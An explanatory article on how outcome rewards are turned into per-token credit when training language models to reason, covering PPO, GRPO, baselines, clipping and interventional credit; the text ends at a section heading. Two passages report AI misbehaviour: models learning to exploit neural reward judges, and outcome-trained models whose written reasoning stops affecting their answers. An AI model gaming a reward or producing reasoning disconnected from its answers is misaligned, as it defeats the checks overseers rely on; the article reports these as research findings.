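# Interventional and observational credit assignment for token-level rewards in training language models to reason

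## How does a reward for the final answer reach individual tokens?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions deserve the reward that follows them. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. The problem takes a new and rather extreme form when large language models are trained to reason. Developers give a model problems in mathematics or programming, let it write out its working at length, and check only the final answer. The check yields one number, which training has to turn into an adjustment for every token (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). A single attempt may contain thirty thousand tokens.

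In its simplest form, standard training gives every token the same credit. Observational and interventional methods aim to improve on this by estimating each token's contribution. Observational methods use patterns in text the model has already generated, without changing it. Interventional methods set or change a token and measure how the chance of a correct answer changes.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

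A language model generates text one token at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The response is everything the model writes after the problem, including both the reasoning and the final answer. The prefix at a given position is the problem plus the tokens generated before that position.

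*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) describes text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. The state is the prefix, and the action is the next token. The next state is the prefix with that token appended, so the environment adds no randomness. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score of the whole response. The policy, written π, is the language model, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to token a after prefix s.

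The score comes from a verifier, a program that checks the answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI gave a mathematical response 1 if its answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not, and ran code against test cases. The company left proofs out of the training set because their correctness is hard to determine. It also chose not to have a neural network judge the reasoning, because it had observed that models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs. A single number for a whole response is called an outcome reward. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the reward here depends only on the final answer.

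With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward from any point is simply the probability of finishing with a correct answer. That makes the central quantities easy to read:

- V(s), the value of prefix s, is the success probability: the chance that the model, continuing from s in its usual way, ends with a correct answer.
- Q(s, a), the action value, is the same chance if the next token is a and the model continues as usual after it.
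- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of token a at prefix s.

Suppose the model solves a problem 60% of the time from some prefix, but 75% of the time if the next token it writes is "cosine". The advantage of "cosine" at that prefix is Q − V = 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15, which measures how much better it is than the model's average choice there. V is the average of Q over the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the advantages at a prefix average to zero under the same weights.

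Appending a token determines the next state and brings no reward until the response ends, so Q(s, a) equals V of the longer prefix, and the advantage is the change in success probability from one prefix to the next. When these changes are added along a whole response, the intermediate probabilities cancel, leaving the final reward minus the success probability at the start. If the model solves a problem 62.5% of the time, the advantages along any correct response to it sum to +0.375, regardless of the response's length.

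### The policy gradient

Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, so as to raise J(θ), the average reward over problems and sampled responses. The direction of steepest increase is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

To compute the update, we sample responses from the model. At each position t, we find the change in the parameters that would make the chosen token more probable after its prefix. We multiply that change by the token's advantage, add the results over positions, and average over responses. A token with a positive advantage becomes more probable, one with a negative advantage becomes less probable, and one with zero advantage contributes nothing to the update.

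Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the formula from the average reward. The identity ∇p = p ∇ log p turns the gradient of that average into the average of each response's reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability, which can be estimated by sampling. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Multiplying the gradient of this sum by the reward for the final answer therefore multiplies every token's term by the same reward, regardless of the token's effect on the answer.

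The formula just described uses the raw reward where the policy gradient above has the advantage. To get from one to the other, we subtract a baseline, a number for how well the model does anyway. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that this does not change the expected update. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and any baseline that does not depend on the chosen token drops out on average. The usual baseline is V(s), which reduces the noise in the update. The final reward minus V(s) is then a single-sample estimate of the advantage. V(s) is unknown, and the two standard algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it.

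### PPO: a second network predicts the value

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, predates reasoning models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it at OpenAI on simulated robots and Atari games, and language-model developers took it over later. Alongside the policy it trains a value network, also called a critic, which predicts V(s) at every prefix. For language models, according to Kazemnejad and colleagues, developers often start the value network as a copy of the model with the output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. One round of training goes like this:

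1. Sample a batch of responses from the current model. Record the probability of each token and the value network's prediction at each prefix.
2. Score each response and place the score on its last token. Earlier tokens get zero, or in many implementations a small penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model.
3. Compute an advantage for every token from the scores and the predictions.
4. Update the model with the policy gradient, usually in several passes over the same batch.
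5. Train the value network to shrink the squared gap between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

Step 3 can estimate a token's credit in two ways. The first is the prediction after the token minus the prediction before it. This equals the true advantage if the value network is exact, but errors in the network become errors in the credit. The second is the final reward minus the prediction before the token. This relies far less on the network, but it also includes the randomness of everything sampled later in the response. PPO normally blends the two using generalized advantage estimation, where a parameter λ sets the mix. Setting λ = 0 gives the first estimate, and λ = 1 gives the second.

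Step 4 needs a safeguard, because repeated passes over one batch can push the model too far. PPO divides each token's new probability by its probability at sampling time and removes the incentive to move this ratio beyond 1 ± ε, with ε typically 0.2. A token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage gets no further push once it reaches 0.12. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. They measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no safeguard. The negative score came from a collapse on one task.

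### GRPO: a group of responses shares one baseline

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that removes the value network. The paper gives two reasons for removing it. The value network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because usually only the last token carries a reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps two sets of weights in memory, the current policy and the reference policy, instead of three.

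GRPO samples a group of responses to the same problem and scores each one. It subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. It then updates the model with the same clipping as PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 and 32 problems per training step, or 512 responses per step.

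Suppose five responses in a group of eight are correct, so the mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625. Without division by the standard deviation, every token in the five correct responses gets an advantage of 1 − 0.625 = +0.375, and every token in the three wrong responses gets 0 − 0.625 = −0.625. The eight responses' advantages sum to zero. Because this method gives uniform credit within each response, an arithmetic slip at token 900 of a correct response gets the same +0.375 as its repair at token 2,000.

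The group mean estimates the success probability at only one prefix, the problem alone. It also includes the response's own score, so it does not strictly meet the condition for a harmless baseline. RLOO, a related method that Shen and colleagues describe, averages only the other responses' scores. In the example, this change only multiplies all the advantages by 8/7.

The example leaves out division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages about +0.77 and −1.29. Liu and colleagues object that this division gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves. They also object that the original formula divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong response of 10,000 tokens then receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 1,000 tokens receives, which favours longer responses among the wrong ones. Their variant,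 Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. In training runs on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it substantially shortened incorrect responses while keeping reasoning performance.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that if all responses in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. This is common on easy problems. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all eight responses in a group of eight right about two times in three.

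DeepSeek-AI compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO can in principle credit each token separately, while GRPO does not. PPO still did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at the common default of 0.95, and did nearly as well with λ at 1. This is only one comparison, but PPO did better with the setting that relies least on the value network's estimates for individual tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this is because the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier in a long response, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial response.

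### How long the responses are

*DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens during training. A year later, DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with a cap of 32,768 tokens and raised it to 65,536 late in training. Average response length grew throughout the run, although no reward term favored longer responses. Liu and colleagues would attribute part of that growth to the length division.

Response lengths vary widely among finished models. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives a typical length of about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems and roughly 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists averages between 13,000 and 31,000 tokens for leading models on that contest and two similar ones. On harder, research-style mathematics, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward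 Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports 22,200 tokens per problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 37,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol Max and 80,300 for Opus 4.6. Responses to AIME problems can also be much shorter. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model on its low-effort setting used 755 and 1,627 tokens on two AIME 2026 problems.

Length also varies widely between problems for the same model. In the baseline runs in *DoubtLess* (2026), a model averaged about 3,300 thinking tokens on the first problem of AIME 2025, but 13% of its runs across the contest used the entire budget of 32,768 tokens.

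Credit assignment here means determining which of those tokens deserve the reward. Suppose one of the five correct responses in the worked example is 20,000 tokens long. If the problem's true success probability is 0.625, the true advantages of the response's tokens sum to +0.375. GRPO gives +0.375 to each token. This is right on average over many samples, but within this one response, the tokens in the decisive step get the same credit as the filler.

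## Why does one verdict on the answer leave each token's contribution unknown?

In the last example, the final reward for the correct 20,000-token response determines only the sum of the tokens' advantages, +0.375. This gives one equation with 20,000 unknowns, so any list of advantages that adds up to +0.375 satisfies it. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) shows that a run's total reward constrains the advantages in this way whenever the environment adds no randomness.

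Suppose the response has three parts. Here are three ways in which its success probability might have moved from 0.625 to 1:

| What happened | Set-up | Choice of method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method decided it | 0 | +0.375 | 0 | +0.375 |
| The calculation decided it | 0 | 0 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| A poor set-up, then a recovery | −0.425 | +0.600 | +0.200 | +0.375 |

The verifier returns 1 in every row, but the right training differs between rows. In the last row the set-up cut the success probability from 0.625 to 0.2, so the model should learn to write it less often. In the other rows the set-up did not change that probability.

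Maximizing reward does not determine how to divide it among tokens either. If two tasks differ only in how they distribute the reward over steps, and the expected total is the same, then the same policy is optimal for both. *RED* (2024), a method for spreading a response's reward over its tokens, relies on this result from earlier work.

Collecting more responses improves estimates of each token's contribution only slowly. A token's advantage compares what follows that token with what follows the alternatives at the same prefix, but responses to one problem soon diverge, so most prefixes in a training batch occur only once. If we could sample from one prefix often enough, we would learn the advantages there, because in plain text generation the prefix contains everything that affects what comes next.

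Even unlimited records can fail to show an action's effect when something outside the text affects the outcome, as it may when a model uses external tools. In Zhang's example, the model's action always matches a hidden coin flip, and the reward is always 1. These records fit two possibilities. In the first, action 1 always works, and action 0 works only when the coin shows 0. In the second, action 0 always works, and action 1 works only when the coin shows 1. Always choosing action 1 instead of action 0 would raise the success rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lower it by the same amount in the second.

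### Correct answers that do not depend on the reasoning

One possible division of the credit gives none to the reasoning. This happens when the model's probability of giving the right answer stays the same throughout the reasoning and changes only when the model writes the answer.

This does happen in training. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model, on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for correct answers. To measure the reasoning's causal importance, they cut it off after each token in turn, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full reasoning. Their score averages the difference over all cut points, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions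 differ. A score of zero means the answer is equally likely wherever the reasoning stops.

They also measured verifiability. They deleted explicit statements of the answer from the reasoning, then gave the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as verifiable if GPT-4o-mini reached the same answer both times.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks finished with a score below 0.1. Gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with gains in importance. On matrix-manipulation problems, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan that skipped the operations.

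A low score is ambiguous, because a few decisive tokens near the start of the reasoning would also produce one. So Yu and colleagues trained the model again on the same tasks, this time to answer directly. On tasks where importance and verifiability had both ended below 0.15, final accuracy was on average 0.053 lower with reasoning than without it. Where either score was higher, accuracy was 0.18 higher with reasoning. This suggests that reasoning contributed little on the low-scoring tasks.

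When the importance score was added to the reward in further runs, importance rose and accuracy stayed about the same. Models can therefore earn the same outcome reward while depending on their reasoning to very different degrees. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and many of the tasks were algorithmic puzzles, so the proportion may be quite different for large models on hard mathematics.

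### Uniform credit is right on average

With a plain policy gradient, giving every token the same credit produces the same expected update as using each token's exact advantage.

To see why, take the credit that a token at position t receives, R − V(s₀), where R is the final reward and s₀ is the problem. This equals the sum of all the advantages in the response, so we can split it into three parts:

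R − V(s₀) = [advantages of earlier tokens] + A(sₜ, aₜ) + [advantages of later tokens]

The prefix already determines the advantages of the earlier tokens. They do not depend on the token chosen at position t, so they act as a baseline and drop out on average. The advantages of the later tokens average to zero whatever the token at position t is, because advantages average to zero at every prefix. Only the token's own advantage survives:

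E[ (R − V(s₀)) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] = E[ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, use a version of this fact that also covers responses from a slightly different policy, as long as nothing clips the correction for the difference. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) criticizes GRPO by similarly splitting a token's update into the token's own signal and "aliased credit" from all the other tokens. It fairly describes the aliased credit as noise, though this noise averages to zero.

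In June 2026, Mishra and colleagues proved that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage if the only reward comes at the end and later rewards are not discounted. The reward still to come is the final reward at every position, and GRPO computes one baseline for the whole group, so the difference between them cannot depend on position. They call this a credit assignment failure because GRPO reinforces the filler in a successful response as much as the one good step that made it succeed. The theorem describes the credit GRPO gives in a single sample. That credit could still be right on average, and the same paper derives GRPO as an ordinary policy-gradient estimator.

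Mishra and colleagues also found that the gradients of the responses in a group lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two, four or eight responses. They attribute this partly to uniform credit. But the gradients of two responses can never span more than two directions, and responses to the same problem resemble each other. Without a matching run that used token-level credit, it is hard to tell how much uniform credit contributed.

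### Where GRPO departs from the plain policy gradient

The argument that uniform credit is right on average leaves out two parts of GRPO that have different effects: the division by the group's standard deviation and the clipping.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards a group's update is

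σ · (average direction of correct responses − average direction of wrong responses)

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and a response's direction is the change in parameters that would make it more probable. Without the division, σ² replaces σ. In the group with five correct responses out of eight, σ is about 0.48 and σ² about 0.23. Either way, a single number multiplies the whole contrast, so for any one problem the expected update keeps its direction.

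Across problems, however, training no longer maximizes the average success probability p. With large groups, it maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p), which explains the extra weight on very easy and very hard problems that Liu and colleagues criticized. A problem with a 5% success rate gets more than twice the extra weight of one with a 50% success rate. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raises the share of gradient weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

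Some algorithms also discard groups in which the responses are all correct or all wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that in the remaining groups, correct responses get too little credit on very hard problems and too much on very easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation does not correct this bias. But the discarded groups would have added nothing to the update, so discarding them also changes how much weight each problem gets without changing the expected direction of its update.

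Clipping can change the direction of the update. In the plain policy gradient, the pushes on all possible next tokens cancel on average, which is why subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update. Clipping limits only some of these pushes, so they no longer cancel. Han and Hu derive the extra term this adds to the expected update, which is generally not zero. Clipping has no effect as long as the model's probabilities match those at sampling time. It begins to matter on later passes over the same batch, or when the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities.

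Experiments with random rewards may show this bias. If the reward is independent of the response, the plain policy gradient averages to zero. Yet *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes earlier reports that one family of models made large gains on a mathematics benchmark after such training. One explanation is that clipping favors tokens that are already probable. With a 20% limit, a token's probability can rise from 0.50 to 0.60, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Other findings conflict with this explanation, and the paper treats the role of clipping bias as an open question.

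### Chance can look like credit

Credit that is right on average is of limited use if each update is mostly noise. In the group of eight, each correct response gets +0.375 per token and each wrong one gets −0.625. If every response opens with either "So" or "Thus", and the choice has no effect on the answer, the true advantage of both words is zero. But by chance, "So" might open four of the five correct responses and one of the three wrong ones. Its net credit would then be 4 × 0.375 − 0.625 = +0.875. "Thus" would open one correct response and two wrong ones, for a net credit of 0.375 − 2 × 0.625 = −0.875, and the update would make "So" more probable.

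This is not an unusual accident. With five responses opening with "So" and five correct, there are 56 equally likely ways for the two to overlap if they are unrelated:

| Correct responses that open with "So" | Arrangements | Net credit for "So" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | +1.875 |
| 4 | 15 | +0.875 |
| 3 | 30 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 10 | −1.125 |

The average over the 56 arrangements is exactly zero, as the derivation promises, but none of the individual arrangements gives zero.

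Now suppose the opening choice does matter. The model is equally likely to choose either of two methods, which succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. The success probability before the choice is 0.6, so the methods' advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. If four of the eight responses use each method, the better method's net credit averages +0.8. That is slightly less than the filler word got by luck, so we cannot tell from a single group which effect is real.

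Repetition would distinguish the better method from the filler word if the model stayed fixed. Over 100 such groups, the better method's total credit would be about +80, while the filler word's would typically be about 7 above or below zero. But in practice the model changes after each batch, and a long response contains thousands of inconsequential choices like "So" or "Thus".

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, proved that the squared true advantages along a response add up, on average over responses to a problem, to V(1 − V), where V is the success probability at the start. This holds because one change in success probability does not predict the next, since anything predictable from the prefix is already part of its success probability. In our example the total is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. Spread over 20,000 tokens, it gives a root-mean-square advantage of about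 0.0034. Uniform credit has a root-mean-square size of 0.48 at every token, about 140 times as large. The mismatch is even larger for most tokens, because a minority account for most of the total.

Uniform credit also often has the wrong sign. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, measured this for whole reasoning steps, because the effects of single tokens are often too small to estimate efficiently. They estimated the probability of success before and after each of 30,000 steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, sampling 128 continuations from the model for each estimate. The estimated probability fell after 32.6% of the steps in correct responses and rose after 30.2% of the steps in wrong ones. Uniform credit would reinforce the harmful steps in correct responses and discourage the helpful steps in wrong ones.

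Some of these signs are probably wrong. With 128 continuations per estimate, the standard error of a change can reach about 0.06, while the average change was only +0.032 in correct responses and −0.021 in incorrect ones.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the noise matters in training. Zhang thinks uniform credit works reasonably well for a single reasoning response, because few of its decisions are critical, and that the serious problems begin when a model acts over many turns. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, are more worried about single responses. The update multiplies one final reward by a sum with a term for every token, and the variance of that sum grows with the response's length. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on single responses, training went well for hundreds of steps and then collapsed as the gradient suddenly surged.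 They attribute the collapse to this variance.

### Which changes to uniform credit are safe?

Many methods try to reduce the noise by adjusting the credit each token receives. Whether this changes the expected update depends on what information they use to adjust the credit.

Subtracting a baseline, which can be any function of the prefix, from a token's credit leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If the baseline is V(sₜ), the success probability at the current prefix, subtracting it removes the contributions of all earlier tokens. The contributions of later tokens remain, so a token near the start still gets very noisy credit.

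Li and colleagues use a baseline that varies with position. At each position, it averages the group's final rewards, giving more weight to responses whose gradients have been larger so far. The ideal version does not depend on the sampled token and adds no bias, but the version they estimate from a group adds a small bias. With this baseline, groups of four matched the performance of groups of 32 and used over 65% fewer tokens. The baseline gives tokens in the same response different advantages, but it does not estimate which tokens affected the answer. Advantages that vary by token therefore don't show that a method has solved credit assignment.

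Another safe change is to replace the final reward with the average reward over many continuations sampled after the token. The average estimates the same quantity, Q(sₜ, aₜ), with less noise.

**Multiplying by a positive weight that depends only on the prefix keeps the direction at each position.** The weight w(sₜ) is the same for every token the model might choose next, so it comes outside the average:

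E[ w(sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) | sₜ ] = w(sₜ) · E[ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) | sₜ ]

One such weight is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how uncertain the model is before it samples a token. This weight changes the size of the expected update from that position but not its direction. The direction of the summed update can still change, because all positions share the same parameters and the weights change their relative influence.

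When later rewards are discounted, meaning they count for less, the policy gradient formula includes a weight that shrinks at later positions. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) reviewed eight algorithms and found that all of them leave this weight out of their updates. Only one of the eight papers that introduced them points out the omission. Training on reasoning problems usually avoids the issue because it does not discount rewards.

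**A weight that depends on the sampled token or on later text can change the direction of the average update.** Suppose a response to the problem with an overall success probability of 0.625 has reached a prefix where that probability is 0.9. The next word is again "So" or "Thus", and the choice doesn't affect the answer. Under uniform credit, each word receives 0.9 − 0.625 = +0.275 on average, and the pushes cancel. If we double the weight on "Thus", it receives +0.55 on average while "So" still receives +0.275. Training then favors "Thus", and more samples will not correct this.

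Subtracting the prefix's own success probability before weighting would prevent this error, because both words would then receive zero on average. GRPO does not estimate that probability, and even the exact value would not help with weights that depend on later text. The original GRPO formula uses such a weight because it divides a response's contribution by its length. If "So" led to shorter responses than "Thus" but had no effect on correctness, it would receive more credit than "Thus" in correct responses and a larger penalty in wrong ones, and these differences would generally not cancel out.

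Several methods that reweight tokens use later text in less obvious ways. Entropy depends only on the prefix, but Zhao and colleagues weight tokens by their entropy rank within the finished response, which depends on later tokens. To justify these weights, they have to assume that the later tokens carry no extra information about the current token's advantage. *ARCA* (2026) considers weights that sum to one over a response, so each weight also depends on the rest of the text.

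A biased update may still train a better model if it is much less noisy. For example, several older reinforcement learning methods used baselines that depended on the chosen action and reported large improvements. In theory, a correction term kept these methods unbiased, but *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined their code and found that the implementations had introduced bias, and that they worked well because this bias came with lower variance. For token weights in language models, whether a biased update helps likely depends on how well the weights match the tokens' real effects on the answer.

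## What separates a token that accompanies success from a token that causes it?

A token's real effect on the answer is a causal quantity, and we can ask about it in more than one way. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, apply to language models a division of such questions that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a model is solving a geometry problem and has to choose how to find a side of a triangle:

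- **Association:** How often are responses correct when they contain the word "cosine"? We can answer this by counting in text the model has already written.
- **Intervention:** How often would the model succeed if we wrote "cosine" at this point ourselves, whatever it was about to write, and let it continue?
- **Counterfactual:** This particular response used "cosine" and was correct. Would it still have been correct with "sine", if everything else had stayed the same, including the luck of the later sampling?

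Association is P(correct | token), and intervention is P(correct | do(token)). *Causality, mediation and time* describes Pearl's do-operator as surgery on a causal diagram that removes the arrows leading into the variable we set and leaves the rest alone. For a token, this means overriding the sampler at one position and letting everything afterwards run as usual.

### A harmless word that looks helpful

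Suppose the word "clearly" has no effect on whether a response is correct. A model meets easy and hard cases in equal numbers and succeeds in 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. It writes "clearly" in 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. With 1,000 cases of each kind, the records look like this:

| | With "clearly" | Without "clearly" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 720 of 800 correct | 180 of 200 correct |
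| Hard cases | 60 of 200 correct | 240 of 800 correct |
| All cases | 780 of 1,000 correct (0.78) | 420 of 1,000 correct (0.42) |

Within each kind of case, the success rate is the same with and without the word. When we pool the cases, a gap of 36 percentage points appears because difficulty is a confounder that influences both the choice of word and the outcome. Whether we inserted "clearly" into every response or deleted it from every response, 60% would be correct.

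If the easy and hard cases are different problems, we can remove the confounding by comparing only responses to the same problem, as GRPO does with its groups. But the two cases could also be different ways of starting the same problem. Suppose half of the responses begin with a good method and half with a poor one, and the model writes "clearly" more often after the good one. All 2,000 responses now answer a single problem, and the table is the same. To remove this confounding, we have to compare responses that share the whole prefix.

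The model's own policy creates the correlation in this second version, because it determines which words follow a good start. Reinforcement learning researchers study a closely related problem called policy confounding. According to *Breaking Habits* (2025), this problem is particularly troublesome when an agent learns only from the behavior of its current policy.

GRPO's expected update is still correct in this example, at least without clipping, because "clearly" and its alternatives receive the same average credit when they follow the same prefix, as "So" and "Thus" did. A method makes the error when it scores words by how well they predict success across many prefixes and then uses those scores as credit.

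### Defining a token's effect

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, give a definition of the ideal interventional credit for a token a after prefix s:

credit(a) = log [ P(correct | do(next token = a), s) / P(correct | s) ]

The denominator is V(s), the success probability before the token. The numerator is the success probability after we set the token and let the model continue. The credit is positive if setting the token raises the chance of success and negative if it lowers it.

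Three conditions let us calculate this from ordinary samples, without setting anything:

- **Consistency:** after we set a token, the model continues just as it would have if it had sampled that token itself.
- **Sequential ignorability:** given the prefix, nothing unobserved influences both the choice of token and the outcome. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls the general form of this condition conditional exchangeability.
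- **Positivity:** the model gives the token a probability above zero at this prefix.

Under these conditions the numerator is Q(s, a), the success rate among continuations in which the model happened to choose a. By Bayes' rule, the same ratio equals the token's share of the successful continuations divided by the token's ordinary probability. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, built a family of reinforcement learning algorithms on this identity.

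Here is the geometry problem with some numbers filled in. The overall success probability at the prefix is 0.60.

| Next word | Probability | Success after it | Share of successful continuations | Interventional credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cosine" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| "sine" | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| anything else | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 | −0.30 |

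The model writes "cosine" at this point 40% of the time, but 50% of its successes contain "cosine" here. The ratio 0.50/0.40 is 1.25, the same as 0.75/0.60, and its natural logarithm is 0.22.

At a single prefix, the log-uplift and the advantage always have the same sign and rank the tokens in the same order, but they can rank tokens from different prefixes differently. A token that raises the success probability from 0.01 to 0.02 has a log-uplift of 0.69, three times that of "cosine", but an advantage of 0.01, a fifteenth that of "cosine". The policy gradient for average success uses the advantage, so a method that used log-uplift instead would give more weight to prefixes from which the model rarely succeeds.

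### At a fixed prefix, sampling is already an experiment

Ignorability is a demanding assumption in most fields, because people who choose a treatment differ from people who don't. Language models are an unusually favorable case because of how they select tokens.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a causal model with two parts. A neural network turns the prefix into a probability distribution. A sampler then uses that distribution and random noise to choose a token. The noise at each position is independent of the noise at every other position.

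Once we fix the prefix, the distribution is fixed too, and the only thing left to vary in the choice of token is the noise at that position. This noise can reach the answer only through the token. Everything later depends on the text so far and on new noise. Learning that the model chose "cosine" therefore tells us nothing about its later luck, and continuations after a sampled "cosine" have the same distribution as continuations after a "cosine" that we inserted:

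P(correct | s, a) = P(correct | s, do(a)) = Q(s, a)

Each sampling step is in effect a small randomized trial. The sampler assigns the treatment by lottery, and we know the odds.

Researchers had made the same point about reinforcement learning in general. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that action values are interventional quantities. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, define an action's causal effect by comparing its result with "what would have happened normally". If the result is the total reward, this effect is exactly the advantage. They don't need the do-operator because they assume that the agent observes the full state and there are no confounders.

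An accurate Q is therefore already interventional, however we obtained it. At a fixed prefix, observational and interventional methods estimate the same quantity. Interventions help because they supply repeated samples from one prefix, which a training batch seldom contains.

We can also intervene on tokens that ordinary sampling never produces. Many systems use top-p sampling, which drops the least probable tokens before drawing one. Positivity fails for the dropped tokens because their probability of being sampled is zero, so no number of ordinary samples would show what follows them. We can still insert one into the text and see what follows.

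### How an estimate stops being causal

Pooling over prefixes breaks the equality, as the "clearly" example showed. A value network can also introduce this pooling unnoticed. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the good method from the poor one, and predicts 0.60 before the next word, 0.78 if that word is "clearly" and 0.42 if it isn't. PPO with λ = 0 uses the change in prediction as credit, so it would give the harmless word +0.18. With λ = 1, the network supplies only a baseline, so the expected update still treats "clearly" correctly.

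Controlling for events that come after a token can also mislead us about its effect. Suppose "cosine" helps only because it leads the model to the right side length more often, and the answer follows from that length. If we compare only responses that found the same side length, "cosine" appears to make no difference, because we have held constant the step through which it helps.

In one experiment by Mesnard and colleagues, an agent sees a number and tries to choose the same number. Its reward includes random noise, and it also receives a feedback signal that mixes the number, the choice and the noise. An agent that extracts only the noise from the feedback can subtract it from the reward and learn faster. If the agent also extracts information about its choice, the extracted information predicts the whole reward, so the estimated advantage goes to zero and the agent stops learning. When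 the researchers weakened the training term that keeps out information about the choice, performance got much worse.

"Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" shows that a later event can safely be used to assign credit to an action only if it is independent of the action, given the state before the action. In the paper's example, Alice plays poorly in a soccer match but wins because a new teammate, Megan, turns out to be excellent. Alice can take Megan's skill into account in hindsight because Alice's play did not cause it. Later text in a response will rarely meet this condition, because the model generated it from a context that included the token whose credit we want to know.

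### Could hidden activations be a common cause?

Shen, Huang and colleagues raise an objection to ignorability. A language model computes a lot that it never writes down, and this unobserved reasoning could, in principle, influence both the next token and the final answer. Conditioning on the text would then leave a confounder in place.

I don't think the objection succeeds against a standard language model, at least in this form.

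A hidden cause can confound a comparison between two responses only if it differs between them. The network computes its activations from the prefix, so two responses that share a prefix also share those activations. The activations therefore cannot confound the comparison.

The activations may well contain the answer long before the model writes it. If so, the success probability will be about the same after every plausible next token, and Q will correctly show that the choice of token hardly matters.

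The objection still applies to numerical error and to state outside the text. Computers round their results, so the same prefix can produce slightly different activations depending on how the software processes it. State outside the text matters if, for instance, a batch mixes responses from two versions of a model, because the newer version might both succeed more often and write "clearly" more often.

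### When the text is not the whole state

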